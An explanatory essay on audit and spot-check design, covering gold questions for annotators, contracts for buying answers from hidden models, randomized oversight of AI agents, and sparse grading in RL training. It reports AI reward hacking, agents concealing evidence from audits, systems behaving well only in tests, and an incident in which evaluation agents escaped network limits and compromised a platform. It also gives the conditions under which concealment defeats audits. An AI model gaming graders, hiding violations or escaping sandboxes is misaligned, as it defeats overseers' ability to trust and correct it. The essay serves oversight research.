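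A company can also keep replacing its gold questions. Google's patent application *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes a system that turns ordinary tasks into gold questions, based on annotators' answers and past accuracy. The system retires older gold questions and any that prove too subjective. Alternatively, the company can choose which tasks to check only after the annotator has finished, so there are no test questions to recognize during the work.

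### Choosing between two chatbot answers

Few of the labeling tasks for language models have an undisputed answer. In one common task, annotators read two responses to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train models to give responses that people prefer.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show why spot checks work poorly here. An annotator who disagrees with the expert may have been careless or may have a different preference. On three of the four datasets they examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator to tell careful work from careless work with reasonable confidence, and an annotator might produce only 1,000 labels a week.

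Suppose that for each pair, 70% of careful people, experts included, would choose the same answer. A careful annotator then agrees with the expert 58% of the time. An annotator who guesses on a fifth of the pairs but is otherwise careful agrees 56.4% of the time. Telling the two apart with a 5% risk of error either way takes about 10,000 checks. If 95% of careful people would choose the same answer, about 190 checks are enough.

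Liu and colleagues propose showing some pairs to the same annotator twice and checking whether he makes the same choice. This needs no expert, and it works even if his tastes are unusual. If a careful annotator contradicts himself on 5% of repeated pairs, about 110 repeats would be enough to distinguish him from one who guesses on a fifth of pairs. However, their model treats carelessness as random guessing. The check would miss someone who always picks the longer answer, because his choices would be perfectly consistent.

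They also compare a fixed bonus for passing a test with pay that rises steadily with the score. A fixed bonus tempts annotators to do just enough to pass. Under either scheme, more checks narrow the gap between the company's result and the one it could get if it saw the annotator's effort directly. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts that gap by about three quarters when pay rises with the score, but by little more than half with a fixed bonus.

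Gold questions avoid the problem of differing tastes by using only pairs with a clear answer. An annotator who guesses on a fifth of the tasks would get about a tenth of these questions wrong, and so would have a 96% chance of making at least one error in 30 of them.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, select these pairs with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answer people prefer. They use the pairs it is most certain about. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about.

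They then recruited 90 annotators and gave each nine pairs, two of which were gold. Annotators who got both right earned a bonus worth half the basic pay. For half the annotators, the gold questions looked like all the others, while for the rest, the same questions included an instruction to pick a particular answer. The table shows how accurate the annotators were on the other seven pairs.

| Type of gold question | Annotators who got both right | Annotators who made an error |
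|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The hidden questions separated good annotators from bad ones somewhat better. The experiment doesn't show that these questions made anyone work harder, because every annotator faced gold questions and could earn the bonus. The seven ordinary pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the results provide little evidence about close calls. Using the clearest pairs as gold questions may make those questions easier to recognize, since most ordinary pairs in many datasets are close.

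### Annotators who use AI

Annotators can now use a language model to pass a gold question without reading it. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers gave text-labelling tasks from earlier studies to 165 online workers in the United States. To discourage AI use, they disabled copy and paste and screened for bots. The workers agreed with the human coders less than language models did, both on tasks where the coders largely agreed with each other and on harder ones.

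An annotator who secretly uses a model may score better on hidden test questions than one who does the work himself. This may do no harm if the company only wants correct labels, though it could buy them more cheaply from the model. But if the company wants to know what people prefer, the model's labels don't show that. Spot checks and repeated pairs have the same weakness, because they test the answers and not where they came from.

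### The price of reuse

Gold questions are cheap because one expert answer can test many annotators, but reusing them also makes them recognizable. Suppose 1,000 annotators each need five checks, an expert answer costs $1, and a label costs 10 cents. Three annotators label each ordinary task, so one expert spot check can cover all three.

| Method | Expert answers | Total cost | Annotators who see each checked task |
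|---|---|---|---|
| 50 gold questions | 50 | $550 | 100 |
| 500 gold questions | 500 | $1,000 | 10 |
| Spot checks | 1,667 | $1,667 | 3, as for any other task |

The larger pool costs almost twice as much as the small one, and annotators still see its questions more than three times as often as ordinary tasks. Spot checks cost three times as much as the small pool, but they select randomly from the real work and also let the company estimate how many of its labels are wrong. Gold questions work like random checks only while annotators can't tell them from ordinary tasks.

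A company can use a few spot checks to find out whether its gold questions still work. If annotators get 95% of the gold questions right but only 80% of comparable ordinary tasks, they have probably learned to recognize the gold questions.

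## Models and experiments in which the audited party is an AI system

A company that pays to use a language model over the internet usually can't see which model produced the answers. The provider may run a cheaper model than the one ordered and keep the difference. The customer could have people judge the answers, but that costs money, so, like a tax office, it has to choose which ones to check.

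### Buying answers from a hidden model

In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) treat this purchase as a contract with two levels of evaluation. The provider chooses a model, and better models cost more to run. The buyer sees a cheap but unreliable signal of quality, such as an answer's length, and can then pay for an inspection that measures quality more accurately. The contract specifies which signals lead to an inspection and what the provider earns in each case. Payments can't be negative (limited liability).

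In the simplest example, the provider can run a useless model at no cost or a good one at a cost of 1. The good model's answer is worth 2 to the buyer. He learns nothing from the cheap signal, but he can pay 1 for an inspection that reveals which model the provider ran. To get the good model, he has to inspect and then pay the provider 1. That leaves him with no net gain, although the answer is worth 1 more than it cost to produce.

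The buyer can spend less on inspections by choosing at random whether to inspect. If he inspects with probability *p*, and pays 1/*p* when he finds the good model and nothing otherwise, the provider still earns 1 on average for running it. The buyer spends an average of only *p* on inspections.

| Chance of inspection | Payment when an inspection finds the good model | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
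| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 |
| 0% | – | 0 |

However small the chance of inspection is, the buyer would do better with a smaller one, but at zero the provider has no reason to run the good model. There is therefore no best contract. Saig and colleagues prove that this is true whenever the buyer would need inspections that cost him something. He can get as close as he likes to what he would gain if inspections were free, but never reach it.

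Ezra and colleagues excluded this scheme from their own model because they considered it useless in practice. In the second-to-last case, the provider is paid for only one answer in 100, and the buyer must be ready to pay 100 for an answer worth 2.

An optimal contract exists again if an inspection can only lower the payment, never raise it. This condition fits software, where closer inspection tends to reveal bugs. The buyer must now pay 1/*p* for uninspected answers too, so inspecting less often raises the payment. If an inspection costs *d*, he spends 1/*p* + *dp* on average.

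With *d* = 1, he does best to inspect every answer, and the lottery does not help him. But if an inspection costs 4 and the answer is worth 6, inspecting every answer leaves him with 1, while inspecting half of them and paying 2 leaves him with 2.

An optimal contract also exists if the buyer commits to the payments but not to the inspections. He would never carry out an inspection that obliged him to pay 100 when he could skip it and pay nothing. He is willing to inspect at random only if inspecting reduces the payment by exactly the cost of the inspection. In the example with *d* = 4, an uninspected answer must then earn the provider 4 + 1/*p*. This amount is lowest when the buyer always inspects, so he gains nothing by inspecting at random.

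Saig and colleagues prove that the option of inspecting at random never hurts the buyer under either restriction. Using optimization software, they also find cases under each restriction in which it strictly helps. They leave open how large the saving can be.

Their experiments don't use lotteries. One used recorded answers from three OpenAI models to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark for comparing language models. The easily observed signal was whether an answer had more than 250 characters. An inspection compared the answer with GPT-4 Turbo's, and they assumed that an answer that was better than GPT-4 Turbo's was worth $2 to the buyer.

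Under the best contract, the buyer inspects every short answer and pays 47 cents if it wins the comparison. The buyer pays 3 cents for a long answer and never inspects it. This is a cutoff rule based on answer length instead of reported income. It gives the provider a reason to run GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three, and leaves the buyer with $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without this kind of selective inspection.

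The second experiment uses SWE-Bench, a set of real bug reports that coding models try to fix. The buyer runs two tests on the provider's work and can then pay for eight more. If tests are cheap, he should run the extra ones on work that passed the first two. If they cost more, he should run them on work that failed the first two, which is rare for a strong model. If they are very expensive, he should not run them at all.

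Both results are calculations of how a rational provider would respond. No provider faced these contracts, and in the calculations the provider can choose only which model to run. A real provider could also pad its short answers past 250 characters to escape inspection, though it would then earn only 3 cents for each.

### Sanctions without a ceiling

Developers who train a model themselves have no such budget. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) point out in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that rewards for AI agents are unbounded and need not cost any money to increase. A developer could therefore promise the enormous reward that no buyer could afford, but a model that learns by trial and error might never encounter a reward that rare.

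If penalties are unlimited too, the deterrence condition allows audits to be as rare as the developer likes. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, ask whether this still holds for an agent that can tamper with evidence. They find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it, if the agent can't find out before it acts whether it will be audited, and if the sanction can go beyond taking back the reward for the task.

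For each way of hiding a violation, the audit probability must be at least

(gain from the violation − cost of hiding it) / (chance that an audit still finds it × sanction).

Suppose a violation is worth 10 to the agent and the sanction is 1,000. If an audit always exposes the violation, auditing 1% of the time is enough to deter it. If the agent can spend 2 on hiding the evidence, so that an audit finds it only a quarter of the time, the audit probability has to rise to 3.2%. A sanction of 10,000 would lower that to 0.32%. But if the agent can erase the evidence completely by spending 6, it gains 4 at any audit rate and under any sanction.

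More auditing can even reduce the number of violators caught. Suppose an agent gains 15 from a violation and faces a sanction of 20 if caught. Hiding the evidence reduces its payoff by 2 and cuts the chance that an audit finds the evidence from 100% to 20%. At an audit rate of 10%, hiding would lower the expected sanction by only 1.6, so the agent doesn't hide the evidence and the auditor catches 10% of violations. At an audit rate of 20%, hiding lowers the expected sanction by 3.2, so the agent hides the evidence and the auditor catches only 4%.

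Secrecy matters most when audits are rare and sanctions are severe. If the agent can give up 2 units of payoff to learn whether an audit is coming, it can limit the violation, worth 10, to cases that won't be audited. The sanction then never applies, and only an audit rate of at least 80% deters the agent, because unaudited cases are then too rare to justify giving up the 2 units. If the auditor draws the cases after the agent has acted, the agent has nothing to learn beforehand.

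Gans and Holden use the theory to explain an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped the network restrictions of a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the tasks the agents discussed with one another had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The scoring program gave credit only for a correct answer, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification. An agent that stopped would get nothing, like the borrower who has nothing left after an honest report, so it had nothing to lose by cheating.

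Credit for stopping would have given the agents something to lose if they were caught cheating. If a correct answer earns 10 points and detection only cancels them, an agent that can't solve the task honestly will cheat unless detection is certain. If stopping earns 4 points, a 60% chance of detection is enough to deter it. Adding a 90-point penalty for being caught lowers the required chance to 6%.

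In Gans and Holden's account, the sanction was too small and the scoring rule was worth investigating because it was fixed in advance, but the evidence of the main violation survived. The theory fits the incident well, though this is one case explained afterwards, and other causes could have produced the same behaviour.

They also concede two points that weaken the case for rare audits. An agent that hides evidence using the provider's computers may use none of its own resources. And a penalty the provider writes into the training objective does not necessarily change how the trained agent ranks its actions. A fine of 1,000 reliably hurts a taxpayer who has the money, but nobody has shown that a large negative number in training has the same effect on an AI agent.

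### A solver and an auditor that learn together

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies two AI models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides which answers to challenge. The paper uses "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely, not that either model thinks about its rewards.

In their model, the solver gets an extra benefit Ω from a bad answer, for instance because people like confident replies. It also receives *r*<sub>A</sub> for a good or unaudited answer and *r*<sub>M</sub> for a bad one that an audit exposes. The auditor earns *r*<sub>catch</sub> for exposing a bad answer, pays *r*<sub>audit</sub> for every audit, and loses a further *r*<sub>fp</sub> if the answer was good. In the only equilibrium,

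share of good answers = (*r*<sub>catch</sub> − *r*<sub>audit</sub>) / (*r*<sub>catch</sub> + *r*<sub>fp</sub>)

share of answers audited = Ω / (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>).

This is the inspection game with a penalty on the auditor for false alarms. If Ω is 10, *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub> is 50, *r*<sub>catch</sub> is 50, *r*<sub>audit</sub> is 5 and the penalty is zero, the formulas give the same 20% audit rate and 10% share of bad answers as before. A penalty of 10 raises the share of bad answers to 25%.

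In theory, the developer can reach any combination of the share of answers audited and the share that are bad by choosing the rewards, but models that learn gradually may not settle there. Suppose 95% of answers are good. The auditor then loses an average of 2.5 per audit, so training leads it to check less. Once it checks fewer than 20% of answers, training leads the solver to give more bad ones. When more than 10% of answers are bad, the auditor starts to check more again, but its audit rate is by then well below 20%, so the answers keep getting worse until the rate climbs back to that level.

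The developer would most like good answers and no audits. No fixed set of rewards can sustain this as long as the solver gains anything from bad answers, so Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards during training. In each round, a controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, both models train under it, and the controller uses the results to choose the next set.

Agarwal and colleagues tried this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open coding model. The solver either wrote a Python program or declined, and the auditor either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or let the program pass. The controller aimed for the highest score on a scale the researchers had chosen. A correct program that the auditor let pass scored 1, a caught error 0.5, declining 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed error −1.

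| Training method | Wrong programs, as a share of all attempts and refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed reward for correctness | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

Changing the rewards led to 52% fewer wrong programs than the best of the other methods. The fixed detailed rewards were among the sets that the controller rated highly by the end, which suggests that changing the rewards mattered, not just which rewards were chosen. But each method had only one training run, so part of the difference may be luck.

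On 400 new problems from LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark, the solver trained with changing rewards was wrong on 56.75%, compared with 84% for the solver trained with a fixed reward for correctness, a relative reduction of 32%. However, the solver trained with changing rewards also solved fewer problems than the other, which solved at most 16%. The whole reduction therefore came from leaving more problems without a complete answer, at least 27% of the 400.

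The trained model chose sensibly when to answer, since its answers were right more often than those of the other models. But on the scale used in training, it scored lower on the new problems than the untrained model. Whether training improved the model depends on how much a refusal is worth compared with an error, and Agarwal and colleagues chose those values.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how to choose a few answers to check, because the auditor looked at every program the solver wrote and the training process ran every program against the correct tests. Developers who only needed to check a fixed share of answers could have a computer draw them at random, which would commit the developers to the audit rate and prevent the cycle. Changing the rewards makes more sense when the auditor has to learn which answers look wrong.

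### Tests that look like real work

A developer may have no usable penalty, only the choice of whether to deploy a system after testing it. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study this case in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*. The system is either aligned, and does what the developer wants, or misaligned. Suppose a misaligned system gains 4 if it misbehaves in deployment, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets 0 if the developer never deploys it. If it can recognize a test, it will behave well until deployment and then misbehave, so the developer learns nothing from testing.

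Now suppose the developer erases the system's memory after each task and makes the tests look exactly like the real one. The system can no longer treat tests differently, so it has to behave well with the same probability *γ* in every task. If the developer runs *N* tests and deploys only after a perfect record, a misaligned system gets

*γ*<sup>*N*</sup> × (4(1 − *γ*) − *γ*)

on average. Its best choice is *γ* = 0.8 × *N*/(*N* + 1). With one test, it behaves well 40% of the time and passes 40% of the time. With ten tests, it behaves well 73% of the time, but the chance that it passes all ten is only 4%. With 30 tests, the chance is 0.05%.

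This model assumes that aligned systems never make mistakes. A real aligned system that made a mistake in 1% of tasks would have a 26% chance of failing at least one of the 30 tests. Strict pass marks cause the same problem for careful annotators.

A developer can sometimes do better by deploying some misaligned systems than by rejecting them all. If good behaviour is worth 1 to him and bad behaviour is worth −1, a system that behaves well 80% of the time is worth 0.6. He can set a cutoff slightly below 80% and promise to deploy any system that behaves well at least that often in a very large number of tests. A misaligned system will then behave well about 80% of the time in both tests and deployment. If half of all systems are misaligned, the developer gains 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 if he screens out every misaligned system.

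The developer gets the extra 0.3 only if he can commit to his promise, though screening works without commitment. If he can't commit and profits from deploying misaligned systems, he would deploy them whatever the tests showed, so the systems would have no reason to behave.

If the developer can't erase the system's memory, he can choose the number of tests at random. If each number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, a misaligned system does best to misbehave at once, and he catches it 99% of the time. Even the screening then depends on commitment, because one time in a hundred he must deploy a system he hasn't tested. Chen and colleagues prove that when the system remembers everything and the developer can't commit, testing is worthless to him.

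Real systems may pick up clues about whether a task is a test. Chen and colleagues show that screening still works with enough tests, provided that every clue the system might see in deployment also appears in tests with some minimum frequency. The number of tests needed can be large. Suppose every deployment contains a clue that only one test in 1,000 contains. A misaligned system can behave perfectly in all the other tests, but it must misbehave in at least a fifth of the tasks with the clue for deployment to be worthwhile to it. The developer would need about 15,000 tests for a 95% chance of catching it.

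These theorems are about a perfectly calculating agent, and Chen and colleagues did not test them on a language model. The theorems also assume that the agent sticks to the plan it would have made before the first task. Philosophers disagree about how to reason when you might be in any of several identical situations, and some of the proposed methods would lead the agent to depart from that plan.

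Clues also distort random audits that a developer uses to estimate how often a system misbehaves. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) shows that the estimate is too low by (1 − audit rate) × (violation rate in unaudited cases − violation rate in audited cases). If the developer audits 20% of cases, and the system breaks the rules in 5% of those and 30% of the rest, the developer will estimate a violation rate of 5% when the true rate is 25%.

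## Checking a small share of outputs in AI training

Developers use checks to train AI models as well as to judge them. Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers and an expert has time to grade 200 of them, or 2%. The developer uses the grades in reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with good grades more likely and those with bad grades less likely. Someone still has to choose which answers to grade, but the assumptions in the audit models may not hold for an AI model in training.

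### Which assumptions carry over

In the tax audit models, a taxpayer knows the audit rule and works out before filing whether cheating pays. Training an AI model doesn't require this foresight. The model writes an answer, the expert grades it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters.

Some models may think about checks anyway. Newer models recognize tests more often (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*) and sometimes say so. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that many properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Even a model that can't tell which answers the expert will grade may behave differently in training than after release.

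Penalties also work differently. The developer can make them as large as he likes, but this may achieve nothing. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on imperfect automatic graders, describe GRPO, a common training method in which the model writes several answers to each question. The algorithm converts each grade *r* into

(*r* − mean grade) / (standard deviation of the grades),

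using the grades for that question. If the only grades are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, changing the fail to −1,000 leaves the result practically the same, because the mean and the standard deviation change with it.

Committing to checks is less of a problem in AI training than for a tax office. A grade for a good answer also trains the model, so the expert's time isn't wasted when he finds no errors. If all checks and training stop, the model stays as it is, whereas taxpayers would start cheating if audits stopped.

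In models of tax audits, audits are usually perfect and the taxpayer's income is fixed before he reports it. In AI training, the experts who check outputs make mistakes, and every round of training changes the model they are checking. Gupta and Joshi cite an automatic grader that rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. A selection rule that works at the start of training may therefore fail later.

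### Grading at random

For each answer, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that would make that answer more likely, by an amount proportional to the grade.

Let *g* be the grade an answer would get and *p* the probability that the expert grades it. The developer counts a graded answer as *g*/*p* and an ungraded one as zero. On average, the answer then counts as

*p* × (*g*/*p*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *g*,

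exactly as if the expert had graded everything. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) uses the same weighting to learn from selectively chosen labels.

The cost is noise. Suppose half of the answers would pass and half would fail. With full grading, the variance of the grade is 0.25. With *p* at 2%, a passing answer counts as 50 if the expert grades it, so the variance is

0.5 × 0.02 × 50² − 0.5² = 24.75.

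The developer can halve the variance by subtracting 0.5 from each grade before dividing by *p*. A graded answer then counts as 25 or −25, and the variance is 0.02 × 25² = 12.5. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update, as *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) explains. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so changing every grade by the same amount can't make all the answers more likely or all of them less likely.

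A variance of 12.5 is still 50 times the variance with full grading, so the developer needs 50 times as many answers to get equally reliable updates. At a 2% grading rate, the model learns about as much from 200 grades spread over 10,000 answers as from 200 answers that are all graded. Random grading therefore saves no expert time, and generating the extra 9,800 answers gains nothing unless the developer has another use for them.

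Training differs from deterrence mainly in that it has no minimum audit rate. If it takes a 20% audit rate to deter cheating, a 2% rate deters nobody, however many tax returns the office receives. In training, a 2% grading rate works as well as any other, given enough answers.

### A cutoff as a training signal

Now suppose the expert grades every answer of up to 250 characters and none of the longer ones. The developer has to decide how to count the long answers. The table shows, for two questions, which answers training would at first make more common.

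| Long answers count as | 30% of short answers pass | 90% of short answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| A pass (1) | Long | Long |
| Halfway (0.5) | Long | Short |
| A fail (0) | Short | Short |

The quality of the long answers makes no difference in any of these cases. Counting them as halfway between a pass and a fail pushes the model towards long answers on the questions it tends to get wrong, even though it looks neutral. Counting them as fails pushes answers into the range the expert has promised to grade, so he may run out of time.

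The developer could give each long answer the average reward of the short answers to the same question. Long answers would then earn no extra reward for their length, but training would still not correct errors in them.

If auditing uses a cutoff based on something the model can't change, such as the subject of the question, the model can't move its outputs across the cutoff. It then improves on the ungraded subjects only if what it learns from the graded ones carries over.

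Experiments show that training moves outputs across audit cutoffs. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do sums with several decimal places. In some runs, the grader accepted any answer that contained a chosen word and graded all the others correctly. This works like a cutoff rule that counts ungraded answers as passes.

Gupta and Joshi report that when the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it, and its accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under a correct grader. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up the result, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the word was at the start and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average.

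In another run, the grader rejected every answer in English, even correct ones. One model learned to answer in Chinese, while the other kept using English but added repetitive words that got its answers past the language detector. Both still learned arithmetic, but later than usual. Rejecting good answers on one side of a line did less harm than accepting bad ones, at least on a single task with errors the researchers had planted.

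### Graders who make mistakes

Random mistakes mostly slow training down. Suppose an expert passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. A right answer then passes 90% of the time and a wrong one 10%, so the average difference in their grades is 0.8 instead of 1. Gupta and Joshi give the general formula for this difference:

*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers passed) − (share of right answers failed).

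As long as *J* is positive, the average update is still in the right direction. If audits missed half of what people hid, a cutoff rule might not deter anyone, but random misses at that rate would only halve the training signal.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on short Python problems and reversed all the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. With 20% of the groups reversed, the model's score late in training was within one percentage point of its score when trained with correct results. The true loss could be as large as 2.9 points, because they had only a few runs and 90 test problems.

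Grading with another model instead of the tests had a larger effect. The best score was 0.90 with the real tests, 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Plesner and colleagues ran each grader only once and can't say which of its errors lowered the score.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a grader tended to accept answers that began like reasoning. After training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Human experts may also have biases, such as favoring confident answers, and their grades would then teach the model to exploit them.

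Occasional accurate grading helps, but not always enough. Egashira and colleagues used the correct grader in one training step out of ten. Accuracy mostly recovered in the cases where it would otherwise have levelled off, but it still collapsed in the cases where it would have collapsed without the correct grader. Preventing collapse required the correct grader in every second step. Even then, the model usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

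### Targeted checks with a random minimum

The argument for targeting is that random checks find few errors once a model is good. If 5% of the 10,000 answers are wrong, 200 random checks find about 10 of the 500 errors. Each error also has a large effect on training. When the average grade is 0.95, a wrong answer graded 0 is 0.95 below average and a right answer graded 1 is only 0.05 above it, so a wrong answer moves the model 19 times as far as a right one.

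Suppose a program that takes little compute flags 1,000 answers that contain half of the errors. The table compares four ways to use the 200 checks. The variance is that of the grades after the developer subtracts 0.95 from each one and divides the result by the answer's probability of being checked.

| Flagged answers checked | Other answers checked | Errors found | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10 | 2.38 |
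| 5% | 1.7% | 17 | 1.94 |
| 11% | 1% | 30 | 2.68 |
| 20% | 0% | 50 | Low, but biased |

The second rule trains the model best. It finds fewer errors than the rules below it, but it reduces the noise by nearly a fifth compared with flat random grading and still corrects the model on all its answers. In general, the best probability of checking an answer is proportional to the square root of the average squared grade for that kind of answer. Errors are nine times as common among the flagged answers, so the expert should check those about three times as often as the others.

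The third rule finds three times as many errors as random grading but makes the updates noisier, because each grade for an unflagged answer counts 100 times. The fourth finds the most errors but never corrects the other 250. If the program flags answers by their length or tone, training can also teach the model to avoid being flagged.

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) describes an early version of the mixed rule. The rule sets a probability of labelling each item, and the paper includes a proof that this never needs many more labels than ordinary learning. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) analyses a version in which the probability can't fall below a fixed minimum. The developer has to record the probability for every answer in order to reweight the grades.

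How much to rely on the program's flags depends on how accurate they are. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) warn that using inaccurate uncertainty scores to choose what to check can give worse estimates than choosing uniformly at random. They mix the two methods according to the quality of the scores, so that the estimate is never worse than with uniform random selection alone.

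A cheap grader can also make use of the answers that the expert never sees. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes an estimator that starts with a program's prediction for every item and uses the expert's labels to correct it. If the program's grade is *f*, an answer counts as *f* when the expert doesn't grade it and as

*f* + (*g* − *f*) / *p*

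when he does. Suppose half of the answers pass, the program agrees with the expert on 90% of them, and the expert grades 2% at random. The variance is then 5.15, compared with 12.5 for the expert's grades alone.

This method corrects for the program's weak spots on average. If the program passes a wrong answer because it contains "python", the answer usually scores 1, but one time in 50 the expert fails it and it scores −49. The average is zero, which is the correct score for a wrong answer.

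However, the noise grows if training leads the model to exploit the program's weak spot. If the program agreed with the expert on only 60% of answers, the variance would rise to 19.85, and the developer would do better without the program. The OPAL estimator lets him avoid this by giving the program's grades less weight as they become less accurate.

### Experiments with few expert labels

In several recent experiments, researchers trained models with a small share of the usual labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of the same model on maths questions and provided correct answers for only 20% of the questions. In most versions, they treated the model's most common answer as correct for the other questions. The table shows average scores on six maths tests.

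| Questions with a correct answer key | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% where the model's answers varied most | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% where the key would change the update most | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labelling questions chosen at random hardly helped. The model kept learning from its own wrong answers to the unlabelled questions, and wrong answers became more common until its performance collapsed. Random selection worked better when Wang and colleagues left out the unlabelled questions. This fits the earlier rule that an ungraded answer should count as zero, unless the developer has a grade they can trust or correct.

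The method in the fourth row is impractical because it requires knowing all the answers beforehand. CARE, which Wang and colleagues designed, uses small classifiers to predict which questions the model answered correctly. It accepts the model's answers to those, requests labels for some of the rest and discards the others. Its advantage therefore comes from discarding bad grades as well as from choosing which labels to request.

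Two other methods needed even fewer labels. With 10% of the labels, *TraPO* (2025) came close to the results of full labelling, and *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results than full labelling. Both use the labelled questions to decide how to learn from the unlabelled ones.

Targeting can also greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed when people choose the better of two answers. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 such choices to match a model trained on 200,000, though a larger model made the choices in place of people. Their method picks pairs of answers whose relative quality is uncertain, but it also updates the model continuously, so targeting explains only part of the gain.

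Researchers disagree about which pairs to label. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and needed as little as a sixth of the usual labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends near-ties, because they are the most ambiguous. Their goals differ somewhat, since the first method is meant to produce data for training the model and the second to learn what people prefer. A developer can test both ideas on their own data by labelling some pairs at random.

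### A fixed rubric or hidden requirements

The expert may also not have time to check everything about an answer. Suppose a good answer meets 20 requirements and he can check four of them. He could check the same four every time, which amounts to a fixed rubric, or pick four at random for each answer.

Lazear's argument for announcing rare checks is weaker for a model that learns only from grades, because even a small average training signal changes its behavior somewhat if the expert grades enough answers.

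When few answers are graded, checking the same requirements in each one still has an advantage. In 200 graded answers, a fixed rubric gives 200 checks of each listed requirement, while random selection gives about 40 checks of each of the 20. If the model meets a requirement half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is 3.5 percentage points with 200 checks and 7.9 with 40. The developer can also put a fixed rubric in the model's instructions. A model that follows instructions well may then apply it to every answer, much as Lazear's students study the announced questions.

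But a fixed rubric can make the model worse overall. Suppose a change of style makes the model 10 percentage points more likely to meet each of the four listed requirements and 5 points less likely to meet each of the other 16. The average answer then meets 0.4 more of the listed requirements and 0.8 fewer of the rest. The fixed rubric rewards this change. Random selection, with each result multiplied by five, gives an average loss of 0.4, which matches the true net change.

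Gupta and Joshi describe a real case of such narrowing. On a logic benchmark, models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether they had sorted the examples correctly. After training, the models sometimes listed the answers one by one instead of finding the rule. One model did this in up to 74% of the hard tests.

A fixed rubric is therefore best when the listed requirements matter far more than the others, or when meeting them also improves the rest of the answer. If only two of the 20 requirements are that important, the expert can check those two every time and pick the other two at random from the remaining 18, multiplying the result for each randomly picked requirement by nine.
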